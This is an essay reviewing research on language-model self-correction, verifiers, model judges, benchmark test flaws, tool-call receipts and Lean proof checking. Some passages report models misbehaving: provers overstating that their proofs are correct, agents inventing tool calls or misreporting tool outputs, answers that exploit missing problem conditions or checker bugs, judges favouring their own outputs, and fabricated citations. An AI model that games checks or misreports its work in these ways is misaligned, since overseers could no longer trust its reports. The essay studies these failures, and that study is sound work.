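In a separate test of its judgment, GPT-4 accepted only 5 of 118 correct colourings (4.2%) and 25 of 382 incorrect ones (6.5%). The likelihood ratio was about 0.65, so its approval was slight evidence that a colouring was wrong. False rejections caused most of the harm, because each one made the model abandon a correct colouring and try again. In Blocksworld, GPT-4 rejected only 15% of correct plans and accepted 19% of incorrect ones, and its critiques helped.

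The comparison with repeated attempts suggests that most of the benefit came from making many guesses and having a reliable way to pick one. But in Blocksworld, naming the first error raised the success rate from 60% to 87%, so Stechly and colleagues' conclusion that the content of the feedback hardly mattered is too strong for that task.

### What changed with newer models

Newer models often do benefit from revision, especially when answers are easy to check. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, had five models revise their answers once. In the SAT problems, the model had to find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, which it can check by substituting them. BBEH is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) contains expert-level questions. The spoiled and repaired rates below follow from the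 published results:

| Model and questions | Accuracy before | Right answers spoiled (h) | Wrong answers repaired (r) | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, SAT | 34.6% | 6% | 50% | 65.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 75.6% | 0% | 73% | 93.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple choice | 35.0% | 38% | 20% | 34.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, BBEH multiple choice | 84.0% | 3.5% | 25% | 85.1% |
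| DeepSeek V3.1, HLE multiple choice | 13.5% | 63% | 17% | 20.0% |

DeepSeek's rise on HLE is weak evidence that it can check its work. It changed nearly two thirds of its right answers to wrong ones, and its score rose only because it had so few right answers at first. Gemini 3 Pro was much more selective about which answers it changed on BBEH, but it started at 84%, and its gain was small enough to be due to chance.

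The SAT results are more impressive, since three of the five models corrected at least two thirds of their wrong answers and made almost none of their right answers wrong. Within BBEH, Stav and colleagues also found larger gains on tasks whose answers are easier to check. This pattern is only suggestive, because two other language models rated how checkable each task was.

Developers now train many models to write out long reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning often includes checks. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, searched models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check". Such phrases appeared in 96% of solutions by Qwen3 and 73% by DeepSeek-R1, but in only 1 to 2% by the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5. The phrases show that a model attempted a check but not whether the check worked. They still help to explain why a separate review adds less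 to the answers of models trained to reason at length.

A separate review can also make a model's answers much worse. Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Output Critique*, applied Self-Refine, a well-known version of the loop, to five sets of puzzles and mathematics problems. The average score fell from 69% to 61% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 73% to 70% for OpenAI's o3-mini. Most of DeepSeek-R1's loss came from the Game of 24, where it corrected a third of its wrong answers but changed 45% of its right answers to wrong ones.

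Wan and colleagues got better results with a method in which the model restates the problem as a list of variables and constraints, then solves it again. This raised DeepSeek-R1's average to 72% and o3-mini's to 78%. But the model gets better instructions for its second attempt without being asked to judge its first. To show that correction matters, the second attempt would have to be compared with a first attempt that used the same restatement.

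Reasoning does not by itself make revision harmful. Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *BiVerify*, tested Self-Refine on 170 competition mathematics problems, with reasoning switched on and off:

| Model | Reasoning | First answer | After Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Off | 44.1% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | On | 88.8% | 83.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Off | 22.9% | 39.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Low | 50.6% | 60.6% |

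GPT-5.4-mini gained ten points even with reasoning on. The loss occurred where 88.8% of the first answers were already right, as expected from the revision formula.

Small models may be unable to correct their mistakes even when they have been shown the right answer. In *More Yap Less Meaning*, Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026) gave models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters the correct answers to questions they had got wrong. Each model wrote itself a hint that did not reveal the answer, then tried again with only the question and the hint. Accuracy rose by only 4.4 points on average, even though the models retried only the questions they had got wrong and so could not lose any correct answers. Gains were smaller when hints were longer, and many of the longer hints contained repetition or invented text. The models might have corrected some of their mistakes on a second attempt without a hint.

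### Why judging can be easier than answering

Self-correction makes sense only if a model can recognise a mistake that it could not avoid. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, give three reasons why judging may be easier than answering. For facts, recognising a name is easier than recalling it. For some computations, such as Sudoku, checking a solution takes far less work than finding one. And people can recognise great prose without being able to write it.

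To measure the gap for facts, Davidson and colleagues compare how often a model gives the right answer with how well it judges a proposed one. The judging score averages how often the model accepts true statements and how often it rejects plausible false ones. They then subtract the score a judge would get by always giving the more common verdict. If 10% of the statements are false, a judge that accepts everything is right 90% of the time, but this correction reduces its score to zero.

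GPT-5.4 was right about half the time when asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013. As a judge, it accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of false ones. At these rates, its acceptance raises a proposed score's chance of being right from 50% to about 87%.

This probably overstates how well the model would judge its own answers. The researchers supplied the false scores, but when the model produces a false score itself, it has already found that score likely. Lu and colleagues had models judge their own answers and those of other models. Checking helped more with Sudoku, logical formulas and mathematics than with factual questions, where judging an answer takes nearly the same knowledge as giving it.

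Davidson and colleagues also examined how the gap arises in training. They taught eight open models invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to recognise the right answer before they could produce it, and when trained on unrelated facts, they forgot how to produce it before they forgot how to recognise it. When the researchers then changed a fact, the models gave the new answer but often accepted the old one too, so a model used as a judge could let an out-of-date answer pass.

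*Hard2Verify* (2025) reports that all three models it tested on very hard, open-ended mathematics problems judged a larger share of their own steps accurately than they had written correctly. This is a low bar, because a model that accepted every step would score the same as the share it wrote correctly. Scoring higher means that the model rejected more wrong steps than right ones, which is the same condition as in the revision formula.

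Missing steps are harder to notice than false ones, because a judge can detect a gap only by working out what should have been there. In an experiment in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026), model judges passed between 78% and 99% of solutions from which the researchers had deleted a necessary step. The largest judge, with 26 billion parameters, passed 95.3% of these and 98% of intact solutions, so its approval was almost no evidence that a solution was complete. It did better on solutions that contained an invented fact, flagging 29% of them.

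### A verifier for the verifier

The Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train this kind of judgment directly. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that writes mathematical proofs in ordinary language and looks for flaws in them. The researchers needed to grade the reasoning itself, because a wrong proof can end in a right answer and many theorems have no final answer to compare.

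They collected 17,503 competition problems and generated proofs with an existing model. Mathematicians gave a sample of these proofs 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor gaps and 0 for one with a fatal error. A model called the verifier learned to list a proof's flaws and then predict its grade. Its reward for the grade was

1 − |predicted grade − expert's grade|

The verifier could still give a bad proof the right low grade while inventing the flaws meant to justify it. Mathematicians therefore also graded a sample of the verifier's criticisms, and Shao and colleagues used those grades to train a second verifier to judge whether the reported flaws exist and whether they justify the grade. They then multiplied the first verifier's reward by the second one's score.

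After this change, the average quality score of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the grades. However, the second verifier assigned those quality scores, and the first had just been trained to get high scores from it. Scores from mathematicians would be more convincing evidence of improvement.

The verifier's grades then served as the reward for training a prover. When Shao and colleagues asked the prover to write a proof and assess it in one response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They responded by rewarding honest self-assessment as well:

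reward = 0.76 × proof's grade + 0.24 × accuracy of the prover's own grade × quality of its self-criticism

The verifier provides the proof's grade, and the accuracy term uses the same formula as the verifier's reward. If the self-criticism gets full marks, the rewards are:

| Verifier's grade for the proof | Prover's own grade | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
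| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

Admitting a failure earns some reward, but never as much as a good proof. The formula does not train the prover to express degrees of confidence. Suppose the prover thinks a proof has a 60% chance of being perfect and a 40% chance of being worthless. Its expected reward is 0.60 if it grades the proof 1, 0.58 if it grades it 0.5, and 0.55 if it grades it 0. It therefore maximises its expected reward by claiming certainty, whereas the squared gap in the calibration reward would have favoured reporting 60%.

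As the prover improved, its mistakes became harder for people to label. For the last two rounds of training, Shao and colleagues replaced human labels with an automatic procedure. The verifier examined each new proof many times, and the second verifier voted on each criticism. If enough analyses giving the lowest grade survived the vote, the proof received that grade, and if no criticism survived, it received 1. The researchers discarded unclear cases.

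Human judgment still entered at several points:

- Mathematicians graded the first proofs and the first criticisms.
- In earlier rounds they labelled new proofs, using the verifier's analyses as an aid.
- They compared some automatic labels with their own judgments, and the two reportedly agreed well.
- They graded the finished system's competition proofs.

In this last assessment the system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. For the hardest problems it began with 64 candidate proofs, had the model analyse each one 64 times, and revised the best for up to 16 rounds. People graded the results, so they are strong evidence that the whole system works, but they do not separate the effect of checking from the effect of making many attempts.

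A Mīmāṃsā philosopher would recognise the problem with stacking verifiers. If a proof needs a verifier, and that verifier needs a second, the second seems to need a third. Shao and colleagues stop at two and rely on the mathematicians, as Vātsyāyana stopped at sources that people use without first confirming them. They can also justify the second verifier with a reason that is absent from the classical regress argument. Deciding whether a reported flaw is real is easier than finding one, so the second verifier can be more reliable than the first without being more capable.

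Automatic labelling is close to Kumārila's rule, since it counts a proof as correct unless the verifier finds a flaw that withstands scrutiny, but it requires a long search first. If one analysis has a 10% chance of finding a certain flaw, 64 independent analyses will all miss it only about once in 850 times. But if the verifier never detects that kind of flaw, they will all miss it every time. The second verifier cannot help, because it examines only the flaws that the first one reports. The prover also starts each round of training as a copy of the verifier, which makes the two more likely to share blind spots.

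### Whether another model is an outside check

A second model's verdict is still a model's judgment, so it is not an outside check in the sense used for tests or reference books. It may nevertheless catch errors that the first model would miss. Lu and colleagues compared 37 open models on nine sets of problems, with three arrangements: a model checking its own answers, those of its own family (such as another size of Qwen3), and those of other families. They measured the benefit as

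gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

In the invented example of 1,000 answers, the gain is 10 points for the lenient self-check and 37 points for the outside test. Lu and colleagues confirmed that the gain predicts how much accuracy improves when a model keeps answering until the checker accepts an answer.

The gains were largest when a model checked answers from a different family and smallest when it checked its own. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or from models in the same family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families. Training in reasoning strengthened this pattern. When the two models came from different families, the gain was smaller the more similar their solutions were.

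Part of the advantage may come from differences in strength. A strong model that checks other families will often be checking weaker models, whose mistakes may be easier to find, while its own mistakes are mostly on questions that were too hard for it. The link with similarity suggests that strength doesn't explain the whole advantage, but similar models may also be similar in strength. Someone choosing a checker for a particular model would do better to measure the gain for that pair.

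Checking by copies of the same model adds less. Huang and colleagues had three copies of GPT-3.5 debate school mathematics problems for two rounds, using nine responses per problem. The final answers were right 83.0% of the time, compared with 88.2% for a majority vote over nine separate responses.

### Favouring one's own work

A model that compares answers may also prefer its own. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) studied this tendency in summaries. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) objects that early measurements confused bias with quality, since a model that writes better answers than its rivals should prefer its own.

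*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, reduces this problem by comparing each model's ranking of its own answers with the other judges' rankings. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places out of eight. Even models whose answers the panel ranked near the bottom did this, so quality alone cannot explain it. But the other judges may share preferences too, so their rankings are not a neutral standard.

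Recognition seems to contribute to models' bias towards their own outputs. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) finds a stronger bias towards outputs that a judge identifies as its own, especially for computer programs. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) separates authorship from writing style by having models judge selections instead of texts. The bias disappeared when the judges were not told who had made a selection. The judges raised the scores of selections labelled as their own and lowered the scores of those labelled as another's, whether or not the labels were true.

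Hiding the author is therefore an easy precaution, but it may not be enough when the style of a text reveals its author. Using a different model as the judge does not remove the problem either. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes earlier findings that judges favour models from their own family and models that behave like them.

### Errors that models share

Even an unbiased judge is of little use if it makes the same mistakes as the model it judges. Davidson and colleagues compared GPT-5.4 with Gemini 3 Flash on past share-market prices. Both models were correct more than 90% of the time, but their failures coincided more than twice as often as expected by chance.

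This leaves plenty of room for one model to catch the other's errors. If each fails on 8% of questions (an invented figure) and they fail together at twice the chance rate, the second model fails on about 16% of the questions the first gets wrong and answers the other 84% correctly. A weaker model can also help. Across three sets of facts, Gemini was more accurate overall, but GPT-5.4 was right in about 15% of the disputes in which either model was right.

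The overlap is a greater problem on hard questions. Ashuach and colleagues found that pairs of small models both succeeded or both failed on about 80% of factual questions. When two models share most of their failures, their agreement on an obscure fact is much weaker evidence than their agreement on a market price.

### How many rounds are worth running

Kumārila said that nobody seeks another cognition after three or four. Most experiments with language models set a similar limit in advance to save computing time, so they cannot show that it is the right limit, though they do show how quickly the returns from further checking fall.

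The clearest figures come from Zou and colleagues, whose method, BiVerify, uses two kinds of check. One tests whether the answer satisfies the conditions of the problem, and the other follows the reasoning from the beginning. The system accepts a solution only when the same version passes both, and it can run up to four checks. Across seven model settings, accuracy rose from 45.6% to 65.7%. The first two checks produced about 17 of those 20 points, and the last two only 3. The models could use programs for algebra and logic during the checks, so the gain did not come from self-checking alone.

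BiVerify corrected 40.3% of wrong first answers and made 4.1% of right ones wrong. The revision formula implies that a method with those rates stops improving accuracy once about 91% of first answers are right. DeepSeek-V4-Flash with reasoning started close to that point, at 88.8%, and ended with the same accuracy.

With a worse check, even one round may be too many. GPT-4 lost four points on school mathematics in its first revision and another 2.5 in its second. It can be worth continuing well past four rounds if the check is better. Stechly and colleagues saw GPT-4 keep improving under a sound verifier before it levelled off. Shao and colleagues also got better proofs as they raised the limit from one attempt to eight, although they graded the proofs with their own verifier. Kumārila's number is therefore a reasonable default for a check of middling quality, but the repair and spoiling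 rates are a better guide.

Kumārila's account of how a cognition can lose and regain its validity also has a parallel in these results. BiVerify repaired 27 answers that later became wrong again, and another 16 answers became correct again after a revision had made them wrong. In Kumārila's example, the walker regains his original belief as soon as the objection to it fails, with no new support. BiVerify is stricter, because a solution has to pass both checks again after any change.

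## Tests, proof checkers and sources as outside checks

Both of BiVerify's checks rely largely on a model's judgment. Running a program, consulting a stored record or using a proof checker can expose a mistake that every model accepts as correct. But each of these outside checks settles a narrow question, and people easily overestimate what a pass shows.

| Check | What goes in | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
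|---|---|---|---|
| Software tests | A program, and inputs with expected results | The program gives those results on those inputs | Other inputs, and whether the expected results are right |
| Tool receipt | A claim, and a signed record of what a tool returned | The claim matches the record | Whether the tool was right |
| Looking up a citation | A claim, and the source it cites | The source exists and supports the claim | Whether the source is right |
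| Proof checker | A formal statement and a formal proof | The statement follows from the listed axioms | Whether the statement means what its author intended |
| Expert referee | A proof in ordinary language | A specialist found no serious gap | Gaps that the specialist missed |

### Software tests

A test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one, so a pass shows only that the program works in that case. SymPy, an algebra library for the programming language Python, had a function for finding the values of x for which xⁿ and a leave the same remainder after division by p. The function missed x = 0 whenever a was a multiple of p, as when a is 289 and p is 17. Tests in which a was never a multiple of p could not have revealed the mistake.

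The report of this bug became one of the 500 programming problems in SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI published in 2024 and developers then widely used to compare models. Each problem starts from a report that programmers had already dealt with in one of 12 open-source projects. The model receives the report and the old code, and has to write a change without seeing the tests. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass if the change solves the problem. The rest already pass and should still pass afterwards.

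OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5%, the tests insisted on details that a correct solution need not have. One problem's tests looked for a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the description never mentions, so a correct solution with any other name failed at once.
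- In 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description left out. The SymPy problem describes one bug, but its tests come from a change that dealt with three.
- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

OpenAI had tried to prevent this. Three experts had reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems before it chose the 500.

Tests that reject correct programs make a failure less informative, while tests that let wrong programs through do the same to a pass. The figures in this table are invented, and 60% of the programs are right before testing:

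| Tests | Right programs that pass | Wrong programs that pass | Chance of being right after a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too strict | 50% | 1% | 99% | 43% |
| Too lenient | 99% | 30% | 83% | 2% |

The 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark, because the auditors picked problems that a model often failed. The faulty problems they found make up about 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems. If no honest solution could pass them, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. This selection also made lenient tests hard to find, since a model usually passes those.

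A later audit did find tests that an incomplete solution could pass. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* examines SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark on which the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter picked out 286 of its 731 public tasks, and five engineers reviewed each of these. They judged 249 tasks broken, 34% of the total. For 9.4% of all the tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little. AI agents reviewing the same tasks put this figure at only 4.1%. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified.

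A model can also pass because it remembers the answer. In OpenAI's probes, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each reproduced the original human solution to at least one problem, and Gemini needed only the problem's identification code. Another problem's tests required a setting called `edit_only` that the problem description did not ask for, and GPT-5.2 recalled it from the software's release notes. A pass from memory is still good evidence that the program does what the tests require, but not that the model could repair a bug it had never seen.

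### Tool records and citations

An AI agent, meaning a model that can use tools such as an email search, may misreport what a tool returned or claim to have used one when it did not. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, describes a system called NabaOS that compares an agent's claims with a record of each tool call:

1. The model requests a tool, and separate software runs it.
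2. That software writes a receipt with the tool's name, the time, the number of results, a few facts such as the senders of emails, and digital fingerprints of the input and output. It signs the receipt with a secret key that the model does not have.
3. The model writes its answer and labels each claim with the kind of evidence behind it and the receipt that supports it.
4. A checking program looks up the receipts and compares them with the claims.

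If the search returned three emails and the model reports five, the numbers do not match. If the model cites a receipt that does not exist, it has invented the tool call.

Basu took the labels from the sources of knowledge in Indian philosophy. A claim that repeats a tool's output counts as perception, "Alice seems worried" as inference, and a statement from a website as testimony. Other labels cover comparison, the absence of results and claims with no evidence. NabaOS makes the model identify its sources, as Vātsyāyana said people do, and then checks what it can. It can check little of an inference, since it can confirm that there are emails from Alice but not that they show she is worried.

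To test the system, Basu wrote 1,800 scenarios in English, Hindi, Chinese and Spanish, and inserted an error into 1,200 of them. There were 200 errors of each kind:

| Inserted error | Detected |
|---|---|
| A tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| "Nothing found" when there were results | 91.3% |
| A wrong fact | 89.1% |
| A wrong number of results | 87.6% |
| An inference stated as a fact | 82.3% |
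| A web source that the agent never opened | 78.4% |

NabaOS also flagged 4% of the correct answers. Basu gives an overall detection rate of 91%, but the six rates average 87%. At the lower rate, the system passes 96% of correct answers and 13% of wrong ones, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of about 7. Basu also tried asking the model twice and flagging any differences. This caught 45% of the errors and flagged 12% of the correct answers, so a pass had a ratio of 1.6, the same as the lenient self-check in the invented example of 1,000 answers.

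The detection rates are weak evidence of how NabaOS would perform in ordinary use. Basu inserted the kinds of error that the system was built to detect, and acknowledges that real errors may be subtler or occur in different proportions. An answer that misleadingly paraphrases a real email could still match its receipt. Detection also depends partly on whether the model follows the labelling instructions, which models did between 85% and 92% of the time. The check could miss many inferences from a model that labelled every guess as tool output.

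In the same test, claims that NabaOS marked as fully verified were right 98.7% of the time. Most of the exceptions had valid receipts from tools that had returned wrong data. The zero-knowledge proofs in Basu's title establish even less about whether an answer is true. They can show, without anyone rerunning the model, that a particular model produced the answer, but they don't check whether it is correct.

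When an agent uses tools that NabaOS cannot observe, NabaOS opens every web page the agent cites, which can expose an invented address. The lookup sometimes fails because a site blocks it or the page has changed. When it succeeds, someone still has to decide whether the page supports the claim.

### What Lean certifies

Lean is a language for writing mathematics so that a computer can check it. A person or an AI writes a statement in exact notation and then a proof. A small program called the kernel checks whether each step follows by fixed rules, and accepts or rejects the proof. Lean treats a statement as a type, much as "whole number" is a type in ordinary programming, and a proof as an object of that type, so the kernel only has to check that the object has the right type. Other software, including AI models, can suggest steps, and the kernel rejects the finished proof if it contains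 a wrong one.

Lean can also list the axioms behind a theorem. Most proofs use only three standard ones: equivalent statements are equal, one can choose an element from any nonempty collection, and one can treat related objects as a single object. If an author leaves a gap with the placeholder `sorry` or adds a convenient axiom, the list shows it.

None of this shows that the formal statement means what its author intended. Mickus and Petkevičius (2026), in *ProofVMM*, illustrate the problem with a well-known inequality:

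√(ab) ≤ (a + b) ÷ 2, for a and b of at least zero

It follows from the fact that (√a − √b)² cannot be negative, since expanding the square gives a − 2√(ab) + b ≥ 0. The kernel would accept a correct proof with any of these conditions:

| Condition in Lean | What the theorem covers |
|---|---|
| a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 0 | The intended claim |
| a ≥ 1 and b ≥ 1 | Less than the intended claim, since it leaves out every number below 1 |
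| a + b ≥ 0 | The intended claim, plus cases that are true only by convention |

The last row depends on how Lean treats operations that normally have no answer. Lean gives the value 0 to division by zero and to the square root of a negative number, so for a = 10 and b = −1 the inequality becomes 0 ≤ 4.5. In one session an AI model wrote 12 to the power 1/7, and Lean treated 1/7 as whole-number division, which gives 0, so the expression equalled 1. The kernel checked the formula correctly under Lean's definitions, but the model had intended the seventh root of 12.

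*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes the kernel as one step in a longer process. People can make mistakes when they translate a problem into Lean, and a missing condition can make a theorem trivially true. Models can also find bugs in the surrounding software that make a proof appear to pass when the kernel never properly checked it. The kernel itself is very reliable but not perfect. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of open problems in Lean, mentions an exploitable bug that Lean's developers have since fixed.

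In *What Has Actually Been Proved?*, Venturim, Silva and Estrada (2026) tested whether models could judge how fully Lean statements covered the originals, using 98 definitions, lemmas and theorems from three projects. Gemini 3.8 Flash classified 91.8% of them correctly and GPT-6 Sol 92.5%, but the two models made different mistakes. According to Mickus and Petkevičius, 17.9% of the items that Gemini called fully formalised had a weaker statement in Lean. GPT-6 Sol never made that mistake, but it recognised only 52.4% of the items that really were formalised. Further kernel checks could not reduce the risk that an item Gemini approved had a weaker statement in Lean.

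Mickus and Petkevičius also audited ten projects that tried to prove there are faster ways to multiply large numbers. The platform hosting them listed five as proved, but only three of those had established the general claim, and the other two covered special cases. In another project, an AI model produced 21 theorems that the kernel accepted, but none helped close the remaining gap in the proof. A single auditor graded the statements, so other people might classify some differently.

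A theorem's statement is usually far shorter than its proof, so people can check it carefully even when they cannot read the rest. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. The proof was written with Anthropic's Claude and was about 17.4 million lines long. Reviewers confirmed that the final statement and its definitions matched the version of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library, and ran independent kernels on the whole proof. They did not need to read every lemma, because a strange lemma in the middle cannot make a false conclusion pass.

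### A hundred conjectures

Khaitan and colleagues studied a model's forecasts about open conjectures and checked the results with Lean, a proof checker. On 12 August 2026 they had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 conjectures in geometric analysis, which uses calculus to study curved shapes such as soap films. The model had to pick problems that it gave at least a 50% chance of settling, by proof or counterexample, in one or two sessions. It stated a probability for each and worked on them until 1 September, with web access and parallel copies of itself. A separate copy had to approve each claimed solution.

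Khaitan and colleagues excluded 13 of the conjectures:

- Eight already had solutions when the model made its forecasts. The model had found two of these while preparing the list, and other people had published six, five of which the list wrongly described as open.
- Three did not state a clear true-or-false question.
- Two lacked a condition that the original problem required, and the model's answers exploited the omission.

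The model solved 9 of the remaining 87 problems, or 10.3%. Its forecasts averaged 0.617, which would have meant about 54 solutions. Their Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have been with a forecast of 50% for every problem. The forecasts were more useful for ranking the problems, with the AUROC of 0.714 mentioned earlier.

| Forecast | Conjectures | Average forecast | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
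| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 2 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 1 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 3 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 3 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0 |

The evidence for the model's ranking is weaker than the evidence for its overconfidence. Five of the nine solutions came from two groups of closely related conjectures, so the model had about six separate successes. When Khaitan and colleagues allowed for such groups, the plausible range for AUROC ran from 0.41 to 0.91, which includes chance. They also do not report how much effort the model spent on each problem. If it worked harder on those it had rated highly, that alone could have improved the ranking.

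The model often mistook a promising first step for most of a proof. It gave a conjecture about a surface called the critical hyperbolic catenoid an 85% chance, then showed only that the conjecture would follow from two further conditions. Lean accepted the proof of this partial result, but the conjecture stayed open.

One of the two answers that exploited a missing condition concerned a conjecture that every function satisfying a certain equation must be quadratic. The equation contains a number a, which the listed version allowed to be zero. When a is zero, both sides are zero for every function the conjecture covers, so the model could offer ½(x² + y²) + x⁴, which is not quadratic, as a counterexample.

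The other conjecture was that a generalised surface made of weighted layers must lie inside a smooth surface if it stays close enough to it near a point. The model constructed a counterexample by stacking infinitely many parallel planes above a flat one, ever closer to it and with weights that shrank extremely fast. The original problem allowed only whole-number weights, but the listed version left out this restriction. Both counterexamples are correct, but neither answers the question that mathematicians had asked.

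All nine solutions have Lean proofs that use only the standard axioms. But Mathlib lacks much of the geometry they need, so Khaitan and colleagues entered some geometric facts as conditions of the theorems. These proofs show only that the conclusion follows if those facts hold, and a list of the axioms used does not include the added conditions. According to the paper's abstract, this affects a couple of questions, but the appendix describes such conditions in eight of the nine solutions, and the ninth builds standard formulas into its definitions. Many of the assumed facts are established results, so the solutions may well be right, but Lean certified less of each argument than the abstract suggests.

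The proofs that needed no assumed geometry were all among the excluded problems. One refutes a conjecture that a certain weighted surface area is below 2 for every convex shape. For a nine-dimensional cube with sides of 4.8 the area is

18 × e^(−1.44) × erf(1.2)⁸ ≈ 2.01

where erf is a standard function from statistics. Anyone with a calculator can check this.

Khaitan and colleagues checked the Lean statements against the informal ones by having one model translate the Lean back into English, without correcting anything, and another compare the translation with the original wording. This caught two mistakes in earlier drafts, including a missing condition that would have made a theorem empty. All 13 formalised results eventually passed, including the two that exploited omissions. The second model presumably compared the translations with the problems as listed, in which case it could not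 have detected errors in the list itself.

The study measured forecasts that a model made before attempting problems it had chosen itself, so it does not show how well a model can judge a finished proof. It also does not cover problems the model gave itself less than a 50% chance of solving. OpenAI's GPT-6 models have since superseded the one in the study, and their forecasts may be better or worse.

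### First Proof and expert referees

Most mathematicians still write proofs in ordinary language, so only a reader can check them. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published ten questions from their own research in February. They had already found the answers but kept them encrypted for about a week, so no model could look them up.

Google DeepMind entered Aletheia, an AI agent for mathematical research, in FirstProof. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) describes running the agent on two versions of Gemini. Both versions offered solutions to the same six problems and none to the other four. Before any expert saw the solutions, a Gemini model reviewed them, rejecting an attempt at a seventh problem and rewriting two solutions it classed as fixable.

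| Problem | Version A: model's review | Version A: experts | Version B: model's review | Version B: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| 5 | Fixable, then revised | Correct | Correct | Misread the question |
| 7 | Fixable, then revised | Critically flawed | Correct | Correct |
| 8 | Correct | Inadequate | Correct | Correct, by 5 votes to 2 |
| 9 | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
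| 10 | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |

Feng and colleagues report that Aletheia solved six problems, counting the better of its two attempts at each. A user with a single attempt would have done worse. The model's review passed twelve solutions, and the experts accepted nine of them.

The flawed solution to problem 7 relied on a rule about the Euler characteristic, a number that describes the shape of a space. Under this rule, the number must be even if a symmetry swaps the points of the space in pairs and leaves none fixed. This holds for suitably finite spaces, but the proof didn't show that its space was one. Shmuel Weinberger, who set the problem, had seen other models make the same mistake when the organisers tried out the questions, so a second model may not have noticed it. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4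 had difficulty showing precisely what was wrong with this proof.

Experts can disagree too. None of the seven who read version B's solution to problem 8 said it contained an error, but most found parts of it vague. They differed over whether a journal would accept it after minor revisions, which was the standard for "correct".

OpenAI also tried the ten problems. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the team thought six of its solutions were likely right, and mathematicians soon pointed to possible gaps in at least one. OpenAI used ChatGPT to help verify the solutions, and people chose the best of several attempts at some problems, so the result does not show how well a model can pick out its own correct proofs.

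The organisers' trials of GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think produced several confidently worded failures. One answer cited a nonexistent paper for its main result, and others solved an easier problem than the one posed. But the best answer to problem 10 was more efficient than the organisers' own solution. On problem 6, Gemini's output was a claimed proof with a vague ending, while ChatGPT's was a statement that it could not answer.

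The second round, in June 2026, had formal refereeing. For *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) recruited 30 mathematicians to grade 39 solutions from four AI systems. The referees did not know which system had written each solution. Between them, the systems solved seven of the ten problems. The referees often found that solutions explained routine steps in great detail but passed quickly over the hardest ones.

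They also found missing or faulty references in at least 23 of the 39 solutions, although some of the systems had tried to check their citations. In at least 12, a citation was wrong, did not support the claim or did not exist. One solution to problem 3 attributed two important lemmas to published work. Neither lemma seems to appear in the cited sources, and the referees found a counterexample to one. Confirming that the cited papers existed would not have exposed the mistake.

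The strongest entrant was ProofCouncil, a system that calls GPT-5.5 Pro and other models many times. *ProofCouncil* (2026) reports that referees accepted its solutions to six problems. A single query to GPT-5.5 Pro solved four of the nine problems that both had completed, at about $12 per problem, compared with about $350 for ProofCouncil.

In the third round, in October, ProofCouncil solved nine of ten new problems and GPT-6 Astra solved seven, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). A system called Siege submitted only five solutions, and the referees accepted three, so the solutions it chose to submit were still not always right.

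### What each check still takes on trust

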